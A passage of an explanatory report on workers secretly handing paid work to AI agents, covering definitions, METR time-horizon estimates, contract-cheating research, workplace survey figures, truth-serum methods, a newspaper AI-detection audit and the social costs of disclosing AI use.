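# Undisclosed delegation of paid work to AI agents and how it could be detected

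## What counts as secretly handing a job to an AI agent?

Undisclosed delegation means that a worker has an AI agent do a substantial part of their paid work without telling the employer or client, who would assume the worker did it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software, files and websites. One reported case is Noah Olsen, a software engineer at a small roofing company in Ohio. Shibu (2025), in *Employees Are Secretly Using This Hack to Do Less Work*, writes that AI finished about half of Olsen's tasks during two years at the company, and that he did not tell his employer and spent the spare hours on Reddit and YouTube. The story came from Business Insider's *AI is letting some workers quietly slack off*, in which Olsen described pasting tasks into a coding agent such as Cursor or Claude Code and working around 20 hours a week instead of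 40. All of these figures come from Olsen's own account.

Universities have long struggled with a close relative of this practice, students who pay others to do their assignments, and much of what anyone knows about detecting it comes from there. The workplace version needs a definition first, because a great deal of ordinary AI use looks similar from a distance. Three conditions have to hold together:

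1. The worker hands an AI agent a substantial part of the paid work.
2. The worker does not tell the person paying for it, whether an employer or a client.
3. That person would otherwise assume that the worker had done it.

### Borderline cases

Whether delegation is "substantial" depends on how much of the whole job the software does, and there is no exact threshold. A spell-checker does almost none of it, and employers assume that staff use one. An account manager who tells a chatbot what to say to a supplier, reads the draft and changes two lines has had help with a few minutes of the day. But a customer-service worker whose agent reads and answers the whole queue has handed over the work the employer pays for, even though each message is small.

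Suppose a firm pays an analyst for 40 hours a week, and the analyst spends one week of every month on a report for management. This month an agent pulls the figures, draws the charts and writes the text. The analyst checks the result for two hours, sends it in and says nothing. All three conditions hold. The analyst may well catch errors in those two hours, but management believes that it is reading the analyst's own analysis.

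A manager who gives the same report to a junior colleague hands over just as much work but deceives nobody, because the firm hired the junior for such tasks and knows that managers pass them down.

Some employers explicitly ask for delegation. Henley (2026), in *Automating my job away*, mentions a friend who runs a startup and tells the team to automate anything they have to do more than twice. An engineer there could give an agent most of the week's coding without telling anyone, and the founder would assume they had. But a client who receives the work may not have been told. Shibu recounts how the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a $290,000 report to the Australian government. An outside researcher found at least 20 AI errors in it, including citations of academic papers that do not exist. Deloitte then added a note that it had used AI to help write the report, and refunded part of the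 fee. "Help write" could mean anything from light editing to drafting the whole report, so the case is borderline both in how much work the AI did and in who knew about it.

Partial disclosure causes a similar problem. If the analyst mentions having "used AI to tidy the wording" when the agent wrote every page, management still wrongly believes the analyst did the work. Disclosure has to convey roughly how much the agent did.

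### Assistance, unapproved tools and second jobs

AI assistance means using AI for part of a task while still doing and directing most of it. This clearly includes a programmer who weighs an AI tool's suggestions line by line, but not one who pastes in the whole assignment and forwards the result. Many people work somewhere in between, and where they fall can change from day to day.

One reasonable objection to drawing the line by who does the work is that checking is work too, and sometimes the hard part. In *supervisory control*, a person oversees a system that does the task, and *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT report, gives examples of how much these jobs differ. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace have well-paid and interesting roles, while people who mind automated machines in factories often earn less. With generative AI, some reviewers do tedious checks of machine output,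 while others interpret and troubleshoot it, which takes more skill. So an analyst who traced every number to its source, threw out the agent's conclusions and wrote new ones could reasonably claim to have done the job with assistance. An analyst who spends two hours on a report that would normally take a week has little time for that. The MIT report also notes that employees have a lot of discretion over how they use these tools, so under the same firm's licence, one colleague may use a tool for assistance while another delegates the job to it.

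With unapproved tools, the worry is instead where the company's data goes. The payroll company Deel describes an incident at Pivot Creative Media, where a team member began testing the AI system Claude on the company network without approval. The founder, Tyler Desjardins, saw it in the logs. The employee didn't know that anyone could see network activity, but nothing in Deel's account suggests that Claude was doing the employee's job. People can use unapproved tools openly in front of colleagues. A search for forbidden software would also miss a worker who delegates a whole report to an agent that the IT department installed.

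Secretly holding a second job is not delegation either, since the worker may do both jobs without an agent. Agents make a second job easier to fit in, and the two practices can occur together, but a secret second job hides another employer, whereas secret delegation hides who or what produced the work. Delegation doesn't depend on idle time either. Olsen would have delegated just as much if the 20 spare hours had gone into extra code for the roofing company.

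These distinctions matter when counting cases, because headline figures include assistance as well as delegation. For example, *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that 61% of workers avoided revealing AI use, a figure that covers both.

### How much of a job an agent can do

Until recently the question hardly arose, because no AI system could carry out a long piece of work from start to finish. The usual measure of progress is the *time horizon*, which the AI-testing nonprofit METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent several times on each task and fits a curve that relates the human time for a task to the agent's chance of success. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour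 horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the agent usually finishes several times faster.

In March 2025 the best models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put public models in November 2026 at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. The exact number is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time barely changed, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of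 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour estimate could mean anything from about 12 to about 62 hours.

Even the low end of that range is more than a working day. When an agent's time horizon is 50 minutes, the worker still has to do and direct a good deal, splitting the job into pieces, giving them to the agent and combining the results. When the agent can handle one to three days of work at a stretch, the worker only has to set the task and judge the result, so the agent is replacing the worker instead of helping.

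METR is cautious about extending this to ordinary paid work, and gives three reasons why a horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its human testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, whereas an experienced employee already knows it. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are also cleaner than most work, because a computer can score the result and there are no colleagues to deal with.

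The gap may be very large on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. I would not rely on the exact ratios, because Naam had to reconstruct the benchmark side from a different index of capability and research at an AI company is a demanding case. But METR's results point in the same direction. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations in its latest round, and its staff judged none of them useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar" on that kind of work.

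All of this matters more to a firm that wants to replace the analyst than to an analyst who wants to delegate the work secretly. The analyst knows the project and can put what matters into the instructions, choose which tasks to hand over, attend the meetings in person, and throw away bad drafts before anyone sees them. An agent that fails half the time would be a poor replacement for an analyst, but it can be very useful to one who can recognise its failures. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that someone who does similar tasks every month will soon learn which ones the agent can do reliably.

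The whole job does not have to fit inside the horizon either. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Much of a monthly report also consists of separate short tasks, such as collecting figures, making a dozen charts, and writing a page on each region. The hard part is probably explaining why sales fell, because there is no answer key. Olsen's two years were over by December 2025, when horizons were at most hours long, and by his account handing off a set of short tasks was already enough to halve his week.

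Freelance work comes closest to METR's test conditions. A client sends a stranger a self-contained brief and gets a file back, which is almost exactly the kind of task agents do best. The client also sees less of the worker than an employer would.

### Contract cheating

In *Eliminating The Successor To Plagiarism?*, Clarke and Lancaster (2006) coined the term *contract cheating* for students submitting, for academic credit, work they had paid contractors to write. They went through postings by hand on RentACoder, an outsourcing site where clients posted programming jobs and freelancers bid for them, and identified 12.3% of the bid requests as contract cheating. That figure is a share of jobs on one website and doesn't show what share of students cheated.

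Clarke and Lancaster concluded that students were forming a habit of cheating, because only 8.1% of the 236 cheaters they identified had made just one request, and over half had requested between two and seven pieces of work. Some of the posters also seemed to be agencies that subcontracted students' assignments, which made it even harder to trace a piece of work to a student.

A year later the same pair widened the definition. In *Assessing Contract Cheating Through Auction Sites*, Lancaster and Clarke (2007) described students who have assessed work completed for them, with no mention of payment. By then they had collected 910 bid requests over two and a half years. They also identified a difficulty that has shaped the field since. Plagiarism software looks for passages that match an existing text, and it finds none in these essays because the work is original.

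Undisclosed delegation to an agent closely resembles contract cheating, because the agent's report is also freshly written, although a degree certifies the student's own ability and a job often does not. Delegation at work is harder to study because an analyst only has to open a program, while the students Clarke and Lancaster counted had to advertise publicly for a contractor.

### Four terms for judging a test

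Every detection method, whether a manager's judgment or software, wrongly flags some human work and misses some work done by agents. Four terms distinguish these mistakes. Suppose 200 analysts each submit a monthly report, and agents secretly wrote 20 of them. A manager reads all the reports and flags those that look suspicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote it | 16 | 4 | 20 |
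| Analyst wrote it | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag, 162 of 180, or 90%. The *base rate* is the share of true cases in the whole group, 20 of 200, or 10%. The *positive predictive value* is the probability that a flagged case is a true one. The manager flagged 34 reports and was right about 16 of them, or 47%, so more than half of the people under suspicion did their own work, despite the test's fairly high sensitivity and specificity.

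That last number depends on how well the manager spots agent-written reports and on how many of the reports agents wrote. If agents had written 100 of the 200 reports, the same manager would flag 80 of them along with 10 honest ones, and 89% of the flags would be right. If agents had written only 10, the manager would flag 8 of them along with 19 honest ones, and 30% of the flags would be right.

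## How common is it, and how far can surveys be trusted?

No direct count of undisclosed delegation seems to exist. The available figures come from surveys about related habits, such as using AI without mentioning it, and from one large check of published newspaper articles. Researchers studying contract cheating faced the same problem years earlier, because students who buy essays have little reason to admit it. They have also done the most work on how much surveys underestimate this kind of behaviour.

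### What students admit

Across 65 studies covering 1978 to 2016, researchers asked 54,514 students whether they had ever paid someone else to do an assignment, and 1,919 (3.5%) said yes. In the samples from 2014 onwards, the share was 15.7%. In seven samples, all from 2009 or earlier, no student admitted it, while in ten others more than 20% did.

The rise is weaker than it looks. Survey year explains only about 14% of the variation between samples. Most of the larger studies took place in North America, but many of the recent ones with high rates did not, so part of the rise may come from a change in who was surveyed. Students in the later samples also admitted more cheating of every kind.

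In a Universitas interview, however, the Australian psychologist Guy Curtis said three long-running studies found that plagiarism and cheating in general fell between 1990 and 2019. The fall was steepest for copying and pasting, which text-matching software catches. Contract cheating, which that software misses, could well have grown while copying shrank.

The level is as uncertain as the trend. In 50 of the 71 samples, researchers took whichever students volunteered. In the 39 samples whose response rates are available or can be estimated, researchers approached 718,526 students and 42,108 answered, fewer than 6%. Someone who has bought essays has good reason to ignore a questionnaire about cheating. In more than half of the samples, the researchers did not report telling students that their answers would be anonymous. These problems probably push the figure down.

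The wording also makes the figure hard to use for detection, because a student who bought one essay in the first year counts the same as one who buys every essay. A lecturer with 200 essays needs to know how many of them came from a contractor, which a count of students who have ever bought one doesn't show. Repeat buying brings the two numbers a little closer. Curtis told Universitas that 62.5% of the students who admitted contract cheating in one of his datasets had done it more than once.

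### Rewarding honest answers

In Australia, ordinary surveys put the share of students who buy assignments at around 2%. Curtis thought this was too low, and compared the surveys to asking people whether they have ever taken a pencil from work. Many will say yes, but some who have done it probably won't, even if the survey is anonymous and nobody will punish them. Those people may not want to look bad or admit it to themselves, or they may find the question intrusive.

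Curtis, McNeill and colleagues (2021) surveyed 4,098 students at six universities and six independent colleges for *Moving beyond self-reports to estimate the prevalence of commercial contract cheating*. According to Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats 'the tip of the iceberg'* (2021), the researchers gave a dollar to charity for every participant and, to encourage honesty, told half of the students that truthful answers would increase the donation. Those students were 2.46 times as likely to admit submitting ghost-written work as students given ordinary instructions.

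The method behind the promise is the *Bayesian truth serum*, a scoring rule that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It works like this:

1. The researchers tell respondents that an algorithm will score how truthful they are, and that high scores earn a reward.
2. Each respondent answers the question, for example "Have you ever bought an assignment?"
3. Each respondent also predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer.
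4. The researchers compare the actual share of each answer with the predicted share. An answer that is more common than people predicted gets a high score.
5. They add a second score for how accurate the respondent's own prediction was, and reward the people with the highest totals.

The score in step 4 is the information score:

information score = log(actual share ÷ geometric mean of predicted shares)

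The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so predictions of 2% and 8% have a geometric mean of 4%, while their ordinary average is 5%. Suppose that 8% of students say they have bought an assignment, and that the geometric mean of the predictions is 4%. The score for "yes" is log(8 ÷ 4), or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If every student predicted 4% for "yes" and 96% for "no", and 92% actually answer "no", the score for "no" is log(92 ÷ 96), or about −0.04. "Yes" scores higher because it was twice as common as the students predicted.

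The prediction score penalizes inaccurate predictions. For each answer, the researchers multiply the actual share by the logarithm of the respondent's predicted share divided by the actual share, then add the results. A student who predicted 4% gets 0.08 × log(4 ÷ 8) + 0.92 × log(96 ÷ 92), or about −0.02, while a student who predicted 8% loses no points. If both scores have equal weight, the 8% who said "yes" get about 0.68 each and the 92% who said "no" get about −0.06 each, and the group's scores add up to zero.

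This should reward honesty because people tend to overestimate how many others are like them. A student who buys essays usually thinks the practice is fairly common and expects other students to guess too low, so they expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. A student who has never bought one expects the same of "no". Each therefore expects to score best by telling the truth, as long as the others do too.

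The scoring does not identify liars, because a buyer who answers "no" gets the same information score as an honest student who answers "no". Researchers don't usually explain the formula, so very few respondents could work out their best answer from it. Instead, they are told that their honesty can be detected and will be rewarded, and the method depends on their believing this.

The 2.46 is also only one step towards the published estimate, since applying it to a 2% admission rate gives about 5%. Curtis and colleagues estimated that 7.9% of students buy and submit ghost-written assignments. They combined the rewarded admission rate with students' guesses about how many of their peers cheat, and with a multiplier for cheats who never confess. If students thought that only half of all buyers would own up, for example, the multiplier would be two. The estimate for students who get pre-written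 work from commercial file-sharing sites was 11.4%.

### Does the truth serum work?

The evidence is mixed. Large experiments in 2017 supported the method for reports of coin flips and dice rolls, where chance determines the honest answer. The method is harder to test on sensitive questions because researchers don't know the true answers, so they usually assume that more admissions mean more honesty.

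Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, tested that assumption with 877 online participants. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which prevents researchers from picking a flattering analysis later. Participants rated ten uncomfortable statements, such as that some groups of people are simply inferior to others, on a five-point scale. One group got ordinary payment. Two others got the truth serum, one with a bonus for the top half of scorers and one with part of the bonus paid midway to build trust.

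Neville and Williams expected the truth serum to increase agreement with these statements, but agreement fell. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average was 25.0 with ordinary payment, 23.1 with the truth serum and 22.9 with the early bonus. They suggest that people may have given socially acceptable answers because they knew an algorithm was examining their responses. Alternatively, some statements may have been less shameful than the researchers had assumed, in which case the lower agreement might be honest. An earlier preregistered study had failed to reproduce a positive finding for the method.

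This doesn't refute the Australian result. Neville and Williams asked about attitudes, not about a matter of fact such as whether someone had bought an essay. The rewards also differed, since the Australian students were raising money for charity and the online participants were earning up to £1 for themselves. But their study makes it hard to rely on the truth serum to give the same correction in any survey.

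For a master's thesis, *A non-monetary truth-telling incentive*, Schneider (2017) asked 736 students in Rotterdam about six kinds of questionable behaviour. Students admitted more under the truth serum than in a plain survey, but an honour code also raised admission rates, and the two methods did not differ significantly. So a good part of the effect could come from reminding people to be honest, with the scoring formula adding little. The Australian estimate is still better than the 2% from ordinary surveys, which is best read as a minimum. But the Australian estimate is not accurate to a decimal place, and the true figure could be 5% or 10%.

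### What workplace surveys ask

Companies have published many surveys about hidden AI use at work, and most of the sponsors sell something related to the result. EMARKETER's *AI at work* summarises a 2025 report by Ivanti, which sells software for managing and securing a firm's computers. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports a figure from PagerDuty, whose software alerts engineers to outages. Tech.co's *Gen Z Most Likely to Sneakily Use AI Without Telling the Boss* covers a survey by the payroll company Gusto, and BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* covers one by the software company Slingshot.

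Two newer surveys come from companies that sell AI products or help people use them. WalkMe, which makes software that guides staff through other software, commissioned the poll described in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (Mealha, 2026) reports the results of a survey from Use.AI, which sells a single subscription to several language models.

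The most careful survey is academic, although the consulting firm KPMG paid for part of it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, using representative samples and questions translated into local languages. Their findings on work come from the more than 32,000 respondents who had jobs.

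| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Over 32,000 workers, 47 countries | Concealing AI use or presenting its output as one's own | 57% of AI users |
| Ivanti, in EMARKETER | Employees in six countries | Keeping AI use secret from the employer | 32% |
| Gusto, in Tech.co | US workers | Using AI without first asking a manager | 45% |
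| PagerDuty, in TechRadar | Office professionals | Using AI tools they thought were not allowed | 66% |
| Slingshot, in BetaNews | Employees of all ages | Keeping AI use quiet | 45% |
| WalkMe, in Lichtenberg | 2,037 US workers | Passing off AI-generated work as one's own | 32.5% |
| Use.AI, in Mealha | 9,684 workers in Europe and the Americas | Submitting AI-assisted work without mentioning it | 39% |
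| Use.AI, in Mealha | The same workers | Accepting praise for work that AI substantially produced | 30% |

Journalists most often quote the 57% figure, which appears to be roughly the average of two survey results. In *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked "At your work, how often have you…" and listed a number of behaviours. Two of them concerned concealment: "Avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and "Presented AI-generated content as your own". Some 61% had done the first at least once and 55% the second. The 57% can't be the share of people who had done at least one of the two, because that share must be 61% or more.

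Every answer except "never" counts towards these percentages. The 61% therefore includes both someone who once let a chatbot polish an email without mentioning it and someone who has one write whole reports every week. Counting only answers from "sometimes" to "very often" lowers the figures to 42% for avoiding disclosure and 39% for presenting AI content as one's own.

The percentages also appear to cover only employees who use AI at work, and 27% of employees never do so intentionally. If so, about 45% of all employees had avoided revealing AI use at least once, and about 31% had done so sometimes or more often. Similarly, Ivanti found that 42% of employees use AI at work. If the 32% who keep it secret are a share of those users, they make up only about 13% of all employees.

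Gusto and PagerDuty asked about permission, not delegation. An analyst who delegates the whole monthly report to an approved agent would truthfully answer "no" to both surveys, while a colleague who openly uses a banned chatbot to find synonyms would answer "yes" to PagerDuty. The 66% and 45% figures are therefore some evidence of how well firms control their software, but almost none of how much work employees delegate to AI.

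Slingshot's 45% has a different weakness. Many of the older respondents said they did not disclose their AI use because they felt no need to, which is different from hiding it. In many firms they would have broken no rule. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 41% of employees said their organisation had no policy or guidance on generative AI, and another 19% did not know whether it had one.

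Concealment rates also vary with circumstances at the firm. Deel cites an April 2026 survey of 1,000 full-time US employees by the job-search site ResumeBuilder, in which 74.3% of workers at companies that had already made layoffs concealed their AI use. A single national percentage does not show such differences between employers.

### Closer to the real question

Use.AI's question about praise comes closest to measuring undisclosed delegation, because it covers work that AI "substantially produced". But a worker could answer "yes" even if the manager knew about the AI. A worker whose agent produces dull weekly spreadsheets might answer "no" because nobody has ever praised them. The question also doesn't distinguish a chatbot that wrote one slide deck from an agent that did a week's work.

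WalkMe's question about passing off AI-generated work is nearly as close, and it was asked in two successive years. The share fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. With about 2,000 respondents, chance would normally move such a figure by only two or three points, so it is unlikely to explain the drop. WalkMe's explanation is that workers have become more comfortable with AI. Some of them may now tell their managers what they do, but others may do what they did in 2025 and no longer think of it as "passing off", and a survey can't distinguish between the two.

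Another survey measured what workers do with the time they save with AI. Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports that Novorésumé, a company that helps people write résumés, surveyed 1,000 full-time US workers in February 2026. Of the 86% who used AI for work, 47% had used it to finish tasks early and then spent the remaining paid hours on personal activities. 13% did so regularly, 22% occasionally, and 12% once or twice. Kurtuy (2026), in *The AI Workplace Audit*, presents the results as evidence of what employees conceal.

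The regular group, about 11% of workers surveyed, resembles Olsen, the roofing company's engineer. But the survey measured idle time, and people can also finish early after doing the work themselves with an AI assistant.

Surveys about agents measure adoption. The Boston Consulting Group's *AI at Work* (2026), which covers 8,989 regular users of AI, found that the integration of agents into workflows had more than doubled since 2025, and that 61% of respondents believed agents could do half of their job within three years. These figures don't show how many people would delegate their work to agents without telling anyone.

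A survey question that measured undisclosed delegation would have to include all three conditions of the definition and a time period. One example is "In the past month, did you submit any piece of work of which an AI agent did more than half, to someone who thought you had done it yourself?" None of the surveys in the table includes a question close to this. A worker could answer "yes" to all their questions without ever having delegated a whole task.

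### Counting from finished work

Researchers can also examine people's work instead of asking them about it. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) did this for journalism in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025 through Pangram, software that estimates whether a language model produced a text. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Pangram Labs, which makes the software.

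The detector flagged 9.1% of the articles, labelling 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that only some passages looked human. A mixed article could be anything from a reporter's own story with a few reworded paragraphs to an AI draft with a new introduction, so the 5.2% is the better guide to delegation.

False alarms probably account for very little of this. Russell and colleagues ran the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used such tools, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 newspaper articles. It flagged 17,059.

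Russell and colleagues also compared Pangram with another commercial detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human and half AI. The two detectors gave the same label to 88.2% of the articles. They matched on 98.4% of those Pangram had labelled human but only 78.4% of those it had labelled AI, probably because they treat mixed text differently. Both detectors can make the same mistake, so these figures don't measure accuracy.

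Few of these newspapers told their readers about AI use. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any mention of AI and found one in only seven articles (3.5%). Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under stated conditions, and two prohibited it.

A reporter works for the newspaper, so using AI is undisclosed delegation only if the editor didn't know, but the audit measured only what readers could see. Some owners clearly run the automation themselves. The detector flagged 81% of the weather reports at Advance Publications, but the chain discloses its use of AI for weather, so no reporter there is deceiving an employer. Another outlet, the Argonaut, was entirely AI-generated, and its reporters were invented.

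The authors' names allow a rough estimate per person. Of the 34,608 writers in the data, 1,453 had at least one flagged article, and 36.1% of those published mostly text that the detector labelled as fully AI-generated. That is about 525 people, or 1.5% of all the writers. Excluding those whose editor knew, and the few who are not real people, would lower the figure. Including the AI text that the detector will have missed, and writers who delegate only one article in ten, would raise it.

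Work from outsiders shows more signs of AI than work from staff. In the summer of 2025, the detector flagged 4.6% of the opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were guest contributors, and almost none were regular columnists. Like freelancers, guests deliver a finished text to an editor who did not watch them write it.

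The opinion pages also give a more consistent measure of the trend than any survey, because a detector applies the same test to every year's articles, while what respondents count as "passing off" can change from one survey to the next. Across 44,803 pieces, the flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

### Why the student correction does not carry over

Multiplying the workplace survey figures by 2.46, the ratio of under-reporting that Curtis and colleagues measured among students, does not correct them for under-reporting by workers. It would raise the 57% reported by Gillespie and colleagues to 140%, and PagerDuty's 66% to 162%. The ratio was measured for an act that few students admit, so it cannot hold for one that more than half of respondents admit.

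The factor was not the same for every act, even within the Australian study. Times Higher Education reports that the reward for honesty made little difference to how many students admitted file-sharing, which Curtis explained by saying that students found it more acceptable. The worse an act seems, the more people hide it and the more admissions a reward produces. Not mentioning chatbot use is common and often breaks no rule, so its factor is probably close to one. Secretly handing a month's work to an AI agent is closer to buying an essay and might have a factor of two or more, but nobody has surveyed people about it, so there is no figure to adjust.

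Workers also have a reason to exaggerate, unlike students who buy essays. Where managers expect staff to use AI, some will claim to use it more than they do, which would offset part of the under-reporting. In WalkMe's 2026 survey, 28.3% of workers admitted that they had pretended to know about AI in a meeting.

The larger problem is that the 2.46 multiplier corrects for dishonest answers, but most of the workplace figures come from questions that cover more than delegation, so they overstate delegation even if every respondent told the truth. Some respondents surely do hide things, which lowers the figures. Because the sizes of these opposing errors are unknown, a single multiplier would give false precision.

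### A defensible range

The better surveys agree reasonably well on how many workers have hidden or not mentioned their AI use at least once. As a share of all workers, not just AI users, the figures from Gillespie and colleagues, WalkMe and Use.AI fall between about 30% and 45%. If Ivanti's figure refers only to AI users, the equivalent share of all workers is well below that range, but it comes from a year when fewer people used AI tools.

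For undisclosed delegation, a defensible range for the share of workers who have done it at least once is much wider, from about 2% to about 30%. The low end comes from the newspaper writers who publish mostly AI text, and the high end from Use.AI's question about praise. Neither is a strict limit. The newspaper data date from the summer of 2025, when agents could handle only much shorter tasks than they can now, so the true figure for late 2026 is probably above 2%. Novorésumé's 11% who regularly finish early with AI falls within this range, but it measures something else and is not a best estimate.

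How often a detector's flags are right depends on the share of the checked documents that agents wrote, which will usually be lower than the share of workers who have ever delegated anything. For the manager in the earlier example, about one flag in seven is right if agents wrote 2% of the reports, the low end of the range, and about three in four are right if agents wrote 30%, the high end.

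## Why do workers keep quiet about it?

Some workers hide their use of an AI agent because they expect to lose something by mentioning it, and others never think to mention it. This affects detection, because a freelancer who saw nothing to report will probably answer honestly when a client asks, while an employee who fears losing their job may lie.

### Freelancers and their clients

The fullest evidence comes from freelance work. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers from platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, where clients hire people for single projects. They then surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients, and collected the clients' rules on AI. Another 100 freelancers read those rules and explained how they interpreted them.

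The interviewees handled disclosure in five ways:

| Practice | What the freelancer does | Share of 41 interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Passive disclosure | Reveals AI use only when the client asks | 39% |
| Framed disclosure | Mentions AI but stresses that it only helped | 22% |
| Situational disclosure | Decides case by case, for example by how sensitive the project is | 20% |
| Full transparency | Mentions AI up front, for example in the proposal | 12% |
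| Non-disclosure | Does not mention AI at all | 7% |

Because there were so few interviewees, 7% is only three people, and only the rough order of the percentages is informative. In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected workers to raise the subject of AI use themselves, but only 8.6% of workers said they did. Over half of workers (53.8%) thought disclosure unnecessary, compared with 40.7% of clients.

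Part of the gap comes from workers' belief that clients can spot AI use. Among workers, 63.5% thought clients could identify it most of the time just by looking at the work. One worker who also taught could tell when students used AI, assumed clients could do the same, and took a client's silence as consent. Clients were much less sure, rating their own ability at 3.11 on a five-point scale whose midpoint meant "sometimes", or around half the time. A freelancer who thinks the client already knows is not trying to deceive anyone, but handing the job to an agent is still undisclosed delegation if the client does not know.

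Freelancers also took large orders with short deadlines and low pay as a sign that the client expected them to use AI. One gave the example of 500 Excel tasks due by the following Wednesday. Others felt that announcing AI use would be awkward, like discussing with a boss which software they use for email. Hwang and colleagues report that fear was not the reason most workers kept quiet.

That may understate the fear, since it is more comfortable to tell an interviewer that disclosure seemed unnecessary than to admit being afraid of losing a contract. The same workers expected that a client who objected could end the contract or demand a refund, and few thought the platform would take their side. The paper's title comes from a worker who decided that the benefits of AI were worth this risk.

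The workers were also talking about all kinds of AI use. Although 78% of clients said they would permit AI, only 4.7% encouraged workers to automate the job entirely. Another 39% wanted them to use AI "as much as possible", which may include handing over the whole job. A freelancer who gives an entire project to an agent therefore has much less reason to assume the client won't mind than one who uses a chatbot for proofreading.

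Freelancers were more willing to disclose AI use the more a client's rules encouraged it. When the rules banned AI, clients expected workers who broke the ban to say so, but workers often saw the ban as a reason to stay silent, because disclosure would confirm their misconduct. A ban may still reduce how many workers use AI.

### What disclosure costs

Experiments suggest that workers are right to fear being judged for using AI. Jessica Reif, a researcher at Duke University, told PsyPost that employees at several organisations had hesitated to use AI because of the social dynamics, not the quality of its output. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants to test whether such hesitation was justified.

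Their poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes three of the experiments:

1. Employees expected others to see them as lazier, less diligent and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got help from another source.
2. Other people did judge AI users this way, both in comparison with employees who had other help and with those who had none.
3. In a hiring task that gave participants a stake in choosing well, those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

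*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) examined how disclosing AI use affects trust. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell each time someone disclosed AI use. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people were told that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked it.

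In the grading experiment, as Glessmer (2025) summarises it, students had less trust in a teacher who had used AI than in one who had used a teaching assistant. People seem to accept a teacher delegating grading to a junior person, just as firms accept managers delegating work, but they are less tolerant of delegation to software.

In their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosing AI use can lower trust. They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse company and reading a dismissal letter from the managing director to a coworker. Half saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a moderate difference of 0.46 standard deviations. Participants who saw the disclosure also found the director less committed and less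 authentic, and the director's methods less typical, and these judgments statistically accounted for the lower trust. In written interviews about a personnel manager who screened applicants with ChatGPT, one respondent complained that the manager was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology". People particularly want human care in a dismissal letter, so the effect may be smaller for a spreadsheet.

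Two other experiments used more ordinary work. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed reviewers identical code and varied only whether the engineer had supposedly used AI. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

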